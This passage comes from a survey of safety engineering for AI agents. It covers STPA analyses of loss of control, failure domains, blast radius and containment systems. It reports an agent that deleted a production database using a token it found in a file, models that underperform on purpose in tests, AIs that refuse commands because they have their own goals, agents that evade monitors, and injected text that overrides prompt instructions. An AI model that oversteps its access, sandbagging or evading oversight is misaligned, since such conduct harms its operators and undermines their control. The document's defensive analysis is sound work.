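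The handbook provides a strict template for unsafe control actions, but its fourth step relies more on the analyst's judgement. That step lists many possible causes but gives no comparable way to write scenarios or check whether any are missing. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) had already described the application of STPA as ad hoc because the method lacked a formal structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a later set of slides, quotes a request to make the fourth step more like the third because "the scenario process feels ad-hoc".

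He responds by deriving four classes of scenario from every unsafe control action. Each class specifies two facts about the control loop, and the analyst must explain how both could be true. The table applies the classes to the case where the approver approves a delete command that targets the production database. The controlled process is the agent, including its harness.

| Class | The two facts | A possible explanation |
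|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The request correctly shows that the target is the production database. The approver approves it. | The approver has seen 40 similar requests that day and clicks without reading. |
| Unsafe feedback | The target is the production database. The request does not show this. | The harness displays the command but not the database it would affect. |
| Unsafe control path | The approver does not approve the command. The agent receives an approval anyway. | A standing approval from an earlier job still applies. |
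| Unsafe process behaviour | The agent receives no approval. It runs the command anyway. | The harness runs any command that nobody refuses within a minute. |

The wording changes slightly for the other three types of unsafe control action, and Thomas provides templates for all 16 combinations of type and class. His contribution is to ask the same four questions about every unsafe control action, so a reviewer can see which questions the analyst has not answered. He acknowledges that the classes are not new, because the handbook already covers all four parts of the loop.

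Thomas also changes the order of work, so that the analyst writes broad scenarios and looks for broad solutions before adding detail to either. In the example, the company could decide to display the target database in every request before anyone studies why approvers click without reading. Thomas requires the added detail to include both causes that involve a failure and causes that don't. He suggests asking the people who know the system, and reports that on a real project they supplied explanations in less than 15 minutes. For a more rigorous analysis, he provides a model of the controller that separates its responsibilities, its beliefs, how it updates those beliefs and how it decides.

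He demonstrates the method on the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. To explain unsafe controller behaviour, the analyst supposes that the touchdown signal correctly shows the lander in the air and asks why the software would shut down the engines anyway. This leads to a requirement, which the lander's software lacked, that the engines may stop only while a landing signal is active. To explain unsafe feedback, the analyst supposes that the sensors work as designed but indicate a landing in mid-air, and asks what could trigger them. One possible trigger is the unfolding of the legs.

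The demonstration is clear, but Thomas knew the cause of the accident when he prepared it. He says that the original safety assessment overlooked the missing requirement because it relied on methods such as fault trees. This explanation is less convincing, because JPL's fault tree included a premature touchdown signal and the experts dismissed it only after being wrongly assured. An analyst using Thomas's method could have asked the right question and received the same wrong answer. The method might still have helped, because its question about a correct signal is more specific than the event in the tree.

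Thomas lists 14 applications of the new process, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software, and says that in every one it found critical scenarios people had previously overlooked. One example is a set of catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. These results are encouraging, but the evaluation is his own, and six of the 14 applications are MIT theses. A second examination of a system may well find new problems whatever method the analysts use. A stronger test would give two similar teams the same system and the same amount of time, with only one team using the new process. Thomas says the process takes longer to learn, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

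Other practitioners are adopting it. MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) cites the new fourth step as an example of the improvements STPA users should follow. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) apply the four classes to a live software service, with an engineer as the controller.

### What STPA and the fault tree each find

Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the older methods found, plus many more. These are the developers' own claims, and their handbook cites workshop presentations for some of the evidence instead of describing the comparisons. In the running example, each method finds something the other misses.

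In the fault tree, the production database's acceptance of the credential was a basic event. STPA explains why an overbroad credential might remain in use, which gives the company something to change. An analyst could have extended the tree below that event, but fault tree analysis doesn't require asking what the operations team knows.

STPA is also better at finding conflicts between correct instructions. In the earlier example of the agent that deletes old backups, an analyst would ask when a deletion leads to a hazard, and find that it does when no newer backup exists. The analyst would then ask how the agent would detect this, and see from the control structure that it receives no signal when the other agent has paused backups.

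Using Thomas's classes, an analyst could have thought of the route by which the agent in the PocketOS incident got its token. Suppose the unsafe control action is that the operations team gives an agent a credential for production data when its task concerns only test data. To find an unsafe control path, the analyst supposes that the team does not do this but the agent receives such a credential anyway, and asks how. One explanation is that somebody left a token in a file the agent can read. The tree for the running example omitted this route because it covered only credentials that the company had issued. The analysis only suggests the possibility, and somebody still has to search the files to find out whether such a token exists.

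The fault tree is more useful when the company needs to compare improvements. It showed that moving the backups out of the credential's reach would help more than issuing fewer overbroad credentials. STPA produces constraints for both problems but no estimate of how much each constraint would help. Minimal cut sets also show how few events could cause a loss, whereas a list of unsafe control actions doesn't show how many safeguards remain after each one.

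The tree also included an administrator who deletes the production database by mistake. The STPA missed this because its control structure diagram has no administrator. Adding one would be easy, but the omission shows how much the results depend on the diagram.

A control structure can also leave out shared locations. Leveson and Thomas explain that it shows commands and information but usually omits physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A control structure for PocketOS could show the database and the backups as separate processes without showing that they shared a storage volume. Vesely and colleagues' practice of labelling events by location would be more likely to reveal this. An analyst could also find it by using Thomas's class for unsafe process behaviour, which requires asking how the backups could disappear without anyone sending a command to delete them.

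The methods work well together because STPA can supply events for the tree. In the case where one credential opens both the database and the backups, the tree gave a probability of permanent loss of 1 in 10,000 per task. Suppose the company then requires human approval for deletions. If requests don't show the target, approvers might accept 95 per cent of wrong deletions, and the probability would hardly change. If requests show the target and approvers accept only 10 per cent, it would fall to 1 in 100,000. These percentages are invented, but the company could measure the real ones by including harmless test requests among the genuine ones.

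## What STPA has found in AI systems, and what it misses

The running example is small, and its main danger was obvious from the start. Researchers have also applied STPA to larger AI systems, where they had to find the dangers.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed of these analyses. It examines a generic AI company whose coding agent writes code and runs commands on the company's own systems. The analysis is based on public material, including safety frameworks, risk reports, a California law on advanced AI (SB 53), and Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of how they monitor their agents. Its aim was to find ways "loss of control" could happen, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

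### A stop command that arrives too late

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They concentrate on intellectual property and human control. All six are losses to the company, so harm to the public counts only indirectly. They justify this limit as a way to keep the system boundary clear, but a regulator would need a different list.

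The table gives their eight hazards. The right-hand column is an addition, and shows how each hazard could appear in the running example.

| Hazard | How it could appear in the running example |
|---|---|
| The AI system has more permissions than its task requires. | The credential opens the production database and the backups. |
| The company uses the system's output without effective independent checks. | Nobody compares the agent's deletion list with the task. |
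| Only automated components filter the monitoring data before a person sees it. | A program summarises the agent's commands and leaves out their targets. |
| Safeguards do not match the system's capabilities or autonomy. | The approval rules date from when the agent could only suggest commands. |
| The task is outside the range for which the company has validated the system. | The company tested the agent only on jobs that named a single database. |
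| The system acts faster than people can detect and intervene. | The agent finishes deleting before anyone reads the alert. |
| The system influences the tests, monitoring or training data used to evaluate it. | The agent writes the script that checks its own deletions. |
| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. | The backups disappear with the database. |

The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which controls the company's code. Together they have seven control actions, from which the researchers derived 22 unsafe control actions. The unsafe action they discuss most is the safety team stopping a running copy of the agent only after it has produced harmful output.

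They give two explanations for the delay. In one, the team correctly recognises that it must stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning signal sits in a queue, or gets lost, before it reaches the team. Allowing the person on duty to stop the agent without a manager's consent would address only the first problem. The second requires getting the alert to that person faster.

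No component has to break in either case. The public material suggests that a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, but the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the database in nine seconds. A stop command can therefore work correctly and still come too late to prevent the damage.

Carlucci and colleagues' table links the late stop command to three hazards, but not to the one that seems to fit best, a system that acts faster than people can intervene. Anyone using the table to trace that hazard's causes would miss the late stop.

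A more serious gap is that the seven control actions don't include approving a code change, although the researchers assume that people normally review the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase. The STPA therefore has no entry for a reviewer who approves a dangerous change. The researchers kept the diagram small on purpose and cover code review with another method.

### Who can withdraw a model

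Carlucci and colleagues examined the company's governance with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis. In STECA, an analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who is supposed to control what, and looks for missing or inconsistent parts. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one for their generic company from the public material.

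They then made a table of 21 control relationships. Each row records who acts, what they do, what they act on, and what feedback they get. If the sources didn't specify one of these, the researchers wrote "absent" instead of guessing. This produced about 50 findings of incomplete or inconsistent controls.

The sources describe monitoring, sandboxes and code review in some detail, but are much less clear about who decides the policies these controls enforce. For example, they describe a mechanism that allows some commands and blocks others, but not who maintains the list of allowed commands. They name no owner for four important tasks: maintaining the policy on what the agent can access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator.

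Carlucci and colleagues highlight that an executive responsible for safety can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but the sources name nobody with the authority to reduce a model's use. This could lengthen the delay before a stop command, because staff would first have to find out who is allowed to give it.

But the gap is narrower than it sounds, because another row of the same table has the same executive making decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. There still seems to be no named person who can withdraw a model already in use when confidence in it falls. The researchers also stress that a company may have such a person and not say so publicly. Their finding is therefore mainly about what outsiders can verify, and a company might be able to resolve it by publishing a job title.

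### How controls weaken together

STPA identifies commands that would be unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues also wanted to know whether a well-designed set of controls could deteriorate without any obvious mistake, so they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), associated with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. FRAM represents a system as activities, called functions, that depend on each other's outputs. The analyst considers how each output varies in ordinary work, then asks what would happen if several were barely acceptable at the same time.

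The model of the company has six functions. Four are daily work: giving the agent tasks, writing code, reviewing and integrating the code, and monitoring the agent. The other two provide the infrastructure and set the policies. Setting policies is especially important because it affects all four kinds of daily work through the agent's permissions and system prompt, the review rules and the alert thresholds.

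Suppose that over several months staff grant the agent a few extra permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent submits more and more code. Each decision may be sensible, but they all come from the same pressures, such as wanting to work faster and being tired of false alarms, and they all reduce the margin of safety. Eventually, a problem that one control would once have caught can get past all of them.

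This resembles a common-cause failure, except that nothing breaks at a single moment. An estimate of how often two checks miss the same cases, made when a system is new, may be too low a year later, even if nobody has deliberately changed how the checks work together.

The researchers describe three other patterns:

- The company replaces the model overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
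- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which the company judges its later work, including any mistakes they contain.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code, and ends up checking whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently. This can happen even to a careful reviewer.

These patterns are plausible, but the researchers have not confirmed that any occur in a real company. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but public documents describe how companies intend the work to be done. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. It normally treats technology as fairly predictable too, an assumption the researchers had to override for the agent. They discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed controls made it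 unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

A company could check for drift by tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

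### A checklist for loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a general table of possible causes that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. The table covers a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and only while the system is in use.

Researchers using STPA went through each part of the control loop and asked how an advanced AI system could cause trouble there. The people in control may know they should switch the system off but be unwilling to because the business depends on it. They may relax a safety rule after a year without accidents, even though that year was just luck. They may believe the system is less capable than it is, perhaps because it deliberately underperformed in tests. The system itself may refuse a command because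 it has different goals, or because it correctly recognizes that the command would be dangerous.

Such prompts are useful because they suggest causes that an engineer used to conventional software might not consider, but their categories overlap. In a sample row, Barrett and colleagues treat an AI system that obeys only when a command suits its goals as a case of a wrong belief held by its controllers. Elsewhere they put the same behaviour under the controlled process. Both choices are reasonable, and the overlap does little harm in a checklist, but it makes the number of rows in each category a poor guide to where most of the danger lies.

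They tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to watch chat conversations for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant, but they were assessing their own work and had no comparison group. They leave out interacting AI agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and malicious people. The table would therefore be of limited help in the earlier example of two agents whose backup instructions conflict.

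Barrett and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Mylius applied STPA to a coding agent that might insert backdoors and leak sensitive information. They report that he found that STPA can identify causes less structured methods may miss.

### Designing controls for an ordinary app

STPA can also help developers design controls that don't exist yet. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies it to a chatbot that recommends walking trails. The app had almost no controls beyond its system prompt and the safeguards built into ChatGPT. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50.

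They designed controls for three of the 50: poor personalisation, no central place to monitor the app, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. When they analysed one proposed control, a dashboard for monitoring performance, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly or keep responding to its alerts. So they added a procedure for reducing false alarms and a person to check each month that the operator was still doing the job.

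This second look at the dashboard is probably the best part of the exercise, because it treats a new control as something that can also go wrong. The choice of hazards is less convincing. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution rather than a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing solutions so early. The researchers also listed recommending trails "during hazardous conditions", which could get somebody killed, but did not develop controls for it. They aimed to illustrate the method and did not measure whether the new controls would make the app safer.

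### Defenders against attackers

Analysts use STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, to identify how an attacker could cause an unsafe control action. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University (2026), describes a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a military base. An AI agent directs the drones, and one person supervises them. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose precautions. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of the method.

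The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the defenders' design. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. The attackers' plan to disguise their soldiers as friendly forces failed because the defenders had given friendly forces machine-readable markers. Another attack succeeded because the drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers could use a distraction to draw the drones away from the real threat, and the defenders had no precaution against this.

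Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but their exercise supports this only weakly, since the defenders missed about half of the attacks. Because both teams used related methods, the exercise also can't show whether defenders with a different method would have done better or worse. It seems to have been done mostly on paper. For example, one attack used printed patterns to hide a person from the drones' image recognition, and the recorded outcome was that it needed to be tested in practice.

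The wargame suggests that analysts are likely to disagree more over specific attacks than over losses or hazards. Both teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards, although the defenders overlooked the possibility that a drone could become uncontrollable. They differed much more over specific attacks.

### Language models as assistants

STPA also becomes laborious in its detailed steps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. If each can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, the team may have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The number of scenarios in this example grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 for each, although the paper describes the growth as potentially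 exponential.

Even so, 16 may be too low. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios from only seven control actions, or roughly 36 for each. They found these too detailed to use, so another instance of the model grouped the scenarios into general types. The paper's text gives about 30 types, but its table lists 35.

In the method of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A language model receives these, including a picture of the diagram, and suggests unsafe control actions and scenarios. An engineer removes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. The researchers set out to measure how many suggestions the engineer would accept and how accurately the model would link related items, such as a hazard and a loss. The acceptance rate helps estimate how much work the model saves, but it can't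 show which dangers both the model and the engineer overlooked.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise earlier evaluations in which about half of the model-generated output, or less, was correct. They also cite a study that found the results unreliable without human intervention. The models tested are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but these findings explain why researchers keep a person in the process.

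That person's time soon becomes the main constraint. According to Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o could analyse all the losses for the trail app in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Reading 1,159 hazards carefully takes much longer, and the researchers found that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable. They also warn that developers may rely too much on the model or do the analysis only superficially.

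### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A language model that helps with safety analysis can itself contribute to harm, for example by inventing a safety standard that an engineer then trusts. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and applied STPA to it. The hazards they found include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description that an attacker has altered to steer the analysis.

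From these they derived eight rules for running the tool, and they wrote another 21 for the analysis it produces. Ordinary code enforces several of them. For instance, the program creates a space for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one. But the model also proposes the list of controllers, and any controller it leaves out gets no spaces.

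The researchers tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing invented sources or being overconfident. They scored each response from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without rules and 1.85 with the 21 rules for analysis, and the share of responses with the top score rose from 10 to 80 per cent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest raised the average only to 1.05. Specific instructions therefore seem to improve what the tool writes, although the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide.

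Tetteh and colleagues also asked models to analyse the tool, then used a keyword search to see which of the eight operating rules' topics appeared in the analyses. A stronger pair of models covered all eight, whereas a weaker pair covered three. The researchers take this as evidence that a capable model can derive the rules from the tool's design, but the rules were already in the models' instructions, so the stronger pair may partly have been repeating them. Better evidence is that the weaker pair covered six of the eight when given no rules. The researchers also report that an earlier result, in which more rules led to better coverage, disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

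The results depend heavily on the choice of model. Given the same description of the tool, GPT-4o produced 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. The longer list may not be better, since no safety engineers independently assessed how many entries were correct or what either model had missed. Tetteh and colleagues consider such an assessment the most important validation still to be done.

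### Limits of the method and replies to them

Different analysts can reach different results with STPA. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and present their findings as one defensible application of the method. They argue that STPA is meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection, not to remove them. This is fair as long as somebody inspects them. The missing approval command in their control structure is easy to find because they published the full list. A company that keeps its analysis private would need an independent reviewer.

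STPA also produces no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their hazards, because any ranking based on public documents would look more precise than it was. They left the ranking to companies, which have incident records and know their reviewers' workloads.

Relying on public documents limits the conclusions, because a company may have controls it doesn't disclose or may neglect controls it describes. Carlucci and colleagues say the public material was more adequate than they had expected for building a control structure. They could not determine from it whether the dangers they identified were real, and they say companies should check each finding against their actual controls.

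The amount of work STPA requires is a practical objection to using it, particularly for small companies. Hong and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said they would need more management support and better incentives before they could adopt hazard analysis. Language models reduce the effort of writing the analysis, but not necessarily the effort of checking it. A company with one coding agent could begin with the agent's most destructive commands, as the running example did, and add others later, but it would have to accept that the analysis is incomplete.

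None of these studies shows that STPA has prevented harm in an AI system. Most of them examine hypothetical systems or propose changes that nobody has yet tested in use, and Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured their tool's output, not what happens when engineers rely on it. The closest example is the wargame, in which the markers on friendly forces helped defeat an imaginary attack by disguised soldiers, but the defenders might well have thought of the markers without STPA.

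## Failure domains and containment boundaries

Any hazard analysis can miss a danger, so a system also needs limits on the damage from faults nobody predicted. Decades before AI agents existed, engineers divided flight computers into parts so that a failure in one could not make another fail.

### Fault containment regions

*Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) defines a fault containment region as a collection of components that keeps working correctly regardless of any fault outside it. Each region needs its own power supply and clock, and electrical isolation on every link to other regions. Two processors that share a power supply therefore belong to the same region, even if their programs are completely separate.

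Aircraft makers later ran several functions on one processor to save weight and money, which removed many of these physical barriers. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), Rushby proposed that the software replacing them should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and dedicated communication lines. The software must therefore protect processor time as well as memory, because one program can harm another by overwriting its data or by occupying the processor until the other misses a deadline. AI agents that share a machine or an account have the same problem. An agent that can't open another agent's files can still stop that agent from working by filling the disk or using up the account's request quota.

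Lala and Harper define the region by what it can withstand. Kopetz, who worked on computer networks for cars and aircraft, instead defines it as a set of components that a single fault may affect together because they share resources. His definition is very close to what cloud engineers call a failure domain.

### Why a healthy component still passes on errors

A containment region protects its components from breaking, but it does not ensure that their inputs are correct. The production database in the running example and the model that wrote the false digest about Hugging Face were both working properly when they accepted wrong inputs. Lala and Harper point out that wrong data can cross a boundary that stops the fault itself, so a system also needs error containment. In a flight computer, several regions can do the same calculation, and each recipient compares the results and discards any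 result that differs from the rest. Kopetz adds that the check must be in a different region from the sender, because the fault that corrupted a message could also corrupt a check in the same region.

Voting works less well for agents than for flight computers. Sound computers with the same input produce the same output, so a disagreement indicates a fault. But two sound agents may write quite different plans, and two agents that agree may share a mistake, as with the correlated checks in the fault tree. It is better to compare an agent's message with a record that the agent did not produce, such as the provider's own list of live databases. Asking the agent to recheck its own list would put the check in the same region as the error.

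### Failure domain, containment boundary and blast radius

A failure domain is the set of components and resources that one fault can bring down together, so it depends on the fault. Copies of a database in two cities are in separate domains for a fire but in the same domain for a stolen password. A containment boundary is an enforced limit that the effects of a fault are not supposed to cross. Jarmak defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required.

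Blast radius is measured from an actor, such as an agent, and depends on what that actor is authorised to do. A power cut has a failure domain but no blast radius in this sense, because it is not an actor with permissions. An agent with two credentials has one blast radius, which covers everything either credential gives access to, even if stealing one credential would expose only part of it.

To find failure domains, an analyst can list what each resource depends on and look for entries that match. This is the same idea as labelling the events in a fault tree. Suppose the company in the running example produces this list:

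| Dependency | Test database | Production database | Backup store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and building | Site A | Site A | Site B |
| Network | Main network | Main network | Main network |
| Credential | The agent's | The agent's | The agent's |
| Storage | Volume 1 | Volume 2 | Volume 3 |
| Administrators | Operations team | Operations team | Operations team |
| Model used by the agents that manage it | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |

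A fire at site A would destroy the live data but not the backups, and a broken volume would affect only one of the three. But the credential is the same in all three columns, so the two copies of the bookings form one failure domain for any misuse of it. The last two rows show less obvious risks: an administrator's stolen password would expose everything, and if a new version of the model misreads database names, every agent that uses it may start misreading them on the same day.

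To find the containment boundaries, the analyst follows each route between two resources and identifies which program or device would block an action. If nobody can name one, nothing enforces the boundary shown on the diagram. To find the blast radius, the analyst starts from the agent and follows every route to its end, including routes through files that contain further credentials, like the one at PocketOS, and through services that will act on the agent's behalf.

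### Separating the backups

Under Jarmak's rule for backups, no credential available to the agent should let it delete, rewrite or replace them, or shorten the time the company keeps them. The agent may still need to know when the last backup succeeded, which it can check on a read-only monitoring page. The power to change backups belongs in a separate administrative domain, where the agent cannot get it even through its normal process for requesting extra permissions.

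A second password does not achieve this if the agent can obtain it. The agent might take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that assigns roles, fetch an administrator's stored token, or have a less restricted program do the deletion. Snapshots have a similar weakness, because the identity that can delete a database can often delete its snapshots too.

Railway's offsite copies of the PocketOS data were behind a containment boundary that worked, although PocketOS had not arranged it.

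Jarmak recommends testing both what such a boundary blocks and what it allows. A forbidden write must fail under the agent's ordinary identity, and the refusal must come from the system that enforces the rule. An approved change must succeed under the temporary identity created for it, while neighbouring destructive actions still fail. A company that tests only the refusals could discover during an emergency that its restore command fails too. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so the company needs to repeat the tests whenever a role, permission or tool changes.

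### The boundaries around an agent

A company may want to protect more than its backups. An agent usually has several boundaries around it, and each leaves something unprotected even when it works perfectly.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system, or a virtual machine around the agent | Anything the agent may properly ask other programs to do |
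| Files | File permissions, which the operating system checks | Disclosure of every file the agent can read |
| Network | A firewall or proxy that blocks unlisted destinations | Harmful requests to listed destinations |
| Identity | Each service, when it checks a credential | Everything in the credential's scope, and any other credential the agent finds |
| Spending | A counter outside the agent that refuses further use | Cheap actions with expensive consequences |
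| Other agents | The software that carries messages between them | False content in permitted messages, and unofficial channels such as shared files |

Jarmak gives two examples of the process and file boundaries from her own systems. The first is a tool that runs scripts from other people's code. It works only inside a container (an isolated environment for running programs), switches off the scripts' network access, and records the isolation settings with each result, so nobody has to rely on the operator's memory. In the second, the code that agents must not change belongs to a different user account, so the operating system blocks them from writing to it.

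Some boundaries between agents are weaker than they look. For example, developers often give each agent its own git worktree, a separate set of working files from the same repository. The worktrees still share branch references and other records, so one agent can change something that another depends on.

The network boundary would probably not have helped PocketOS. The deletion request went to the company's own cloud provider, which any sensible list of permitted destinations would include. A spending limit would not have helped either, because one deletion request costs almost nothing. Spending limits are better at stopping an agent that keeps repeating an expensive operation. A limit on irreversible actions would have been closer to what the company needed, but even a limit of one would have allowed the deletion.

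This leaves the identity boundary, which depends on what the provider offers. If a provider's permissions can't allow some operations while refusing others, Jarmak suggests putting a service in front of the provider that accepts only certain requests. The agent could also work in an isolated copy where deletions don't matter. If neither is possible, a person has to approve each destructive request.

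### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a boundary

Many owners write "always ask before deleting" in their agent's instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not enforce the rule. It compares the language model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the surrounding software to the kernel, the core of the operating system that decides what each program may do. Safety guidance in a text file takes effect only through the model, so text that enters the context later can override it.

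Kopetz's rule about checks leads to the same conclusion. The instruction is in the same context as the false note or injected text that causes the failure, and the same model interprets both. The instruction can also fail when nothing conflicts with it, as in the earlier loss scenario where the agent mistook production data for test data.

A simple test of a containment boundary is whether it would block the worst command the model could produce, once the model has produced it. An instruction to the model always fails this test. Instructions may still be worth having because good ones reduce the number of bad commands and unnecessary approval requests, but they don't limit the damage a bad command can do.

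Moving a rule from the prompt into code helps only if the faulty part of the system can't interfere with that code. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, and three related systems. All four checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took control of the text-processing code might be able to disable the check as well. This weakness was present even in NemoClaw, one of the four, which is a wrapper designed to put an existing agent inside a secure environment.

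### A formal definition of blast radius

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents, which raises the question of how much authority each should receive. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system that tracks authority along a chain from a person to a coordinating agent, its sub-agents and their tools. A gateway outside the models checks every action against the authority that remains. For the agent *p*ᵢ at position *i* in the chain, the maximal blast radius is:

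BR_max(*p*ᵢ) = R(S(*p*ᵢ)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*p*ᵢ) − β_consumed(*p*ᵢ)}

S(*p*ᵢ) is the agent's scope, and R(S(*p*ᵢ)) is the set of resources that the scope permits. Each resource *r* has a value blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, for how much damage its use could cause. β_max is the agent's limit on the total of these values, and β_consumed is the amount already used. The blast radius is therefore the set of permitted resources whose blast values are each no greater than the remaining amount, β_max − β_consumed.

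In the next table, a coordinating agent passes work to a sub-agent. The invented blast values are 0.1 for the test database, 0.7 for production and 0.9 for the backups.

| | Coordinating agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted resources | Test, production, backups | Test, production |
| Ceiling | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Already consumed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Remaining | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Maximal blast radius | Test, production | Test |

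The coordinating agent's scope includes the backups, but they are outside its blast radius because acting on them would use 0.9 of a budget that has only 0.8 left. The sub-agent can't act on production either, because doing so would exceed the available budget.

Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows along the chain:

BR_max(*p*ᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(*p*ᵢ₋₁) for every *i*

Each agent's permitted resources are a subset of the previous agent's. Its ceiling is no higher, and its consumed total starts from the previous agent's total and can only rise, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that passes both tests for the later agent therefore also passes them for the earlier one. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do only the damage that its position in the chain allows.

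The result depends on three assumptions: the scope narrows at every step, the consumed total carries over, and every agent uses the same blast values. The second assumption is easy to break. If the coordinating agent had already used 0.5 of its 0.9 ceiling, the remaining 0.4 would not be enough for production. A sub-agent with the same ceiling and a count starting at zero would have enough, so delegation would restore authority that the first agent had used up. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker can't compromise the gateway or the records it relies on.

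Under the theorem, the blast radius cannot grow, but it may stay the same at every step. If the company gives the coordinating agent an overbroad credential and a high ceiling, and every sub-agent inherits both, the theorem still holds, but any of them can delete the bookings. The formula also cannot correct inaccurate blast values. Someone who rated PocketOS's storage volume without knowing that it also held the backups would have given it too low a value.

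Muruaga tested the system by assuming that an attacker had already taken over the model. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking jobs, the test harness inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data or money from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type, to zero. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent.

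Much of the protection against data theft comes from rules that forbid combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending something outside the company. These rules have to be complete. In a separate set of tests, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 per cent. Attacks in those tests that needed only a single permitted action still succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time.

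That last figure is most relevant to the running example, because deleting the production database is a single action that the credential permits. Muruaga's system could block the deletion if the person who starts the task declares in advance that it covers only the test database. But this relies on the company to limit the task correctly, which it failed to do with the credential. All the tests used synthetic tasks, and Muruaga designed the attacks himself, so the system's performance in a real company is unknown.

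### Containing bad data after other agents have read it

Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from passing a false statement to another agent that is allowed to read it. By the time somebody notices, several agents may have acted on it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) presents a system for containing the error at that point.

Their agents never hold the passwords for devices or for the messaging system. A supervising program on each machine passes on their messages, carries out their actions and records what each agent has read. A central controller combines these records into a graph of how information has spread. When an alert identifies a bad item, the controller follows the graph forward to every task that has used it. It can then respond in two ways:

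- Full quarantine pauses every affected task and blocks everything those tasks have produced.
- The optimised cut looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the bad data from actions the owner has marked as protected. It might withdraw an assistant's permission to control a lamp but let it go on answering questions.

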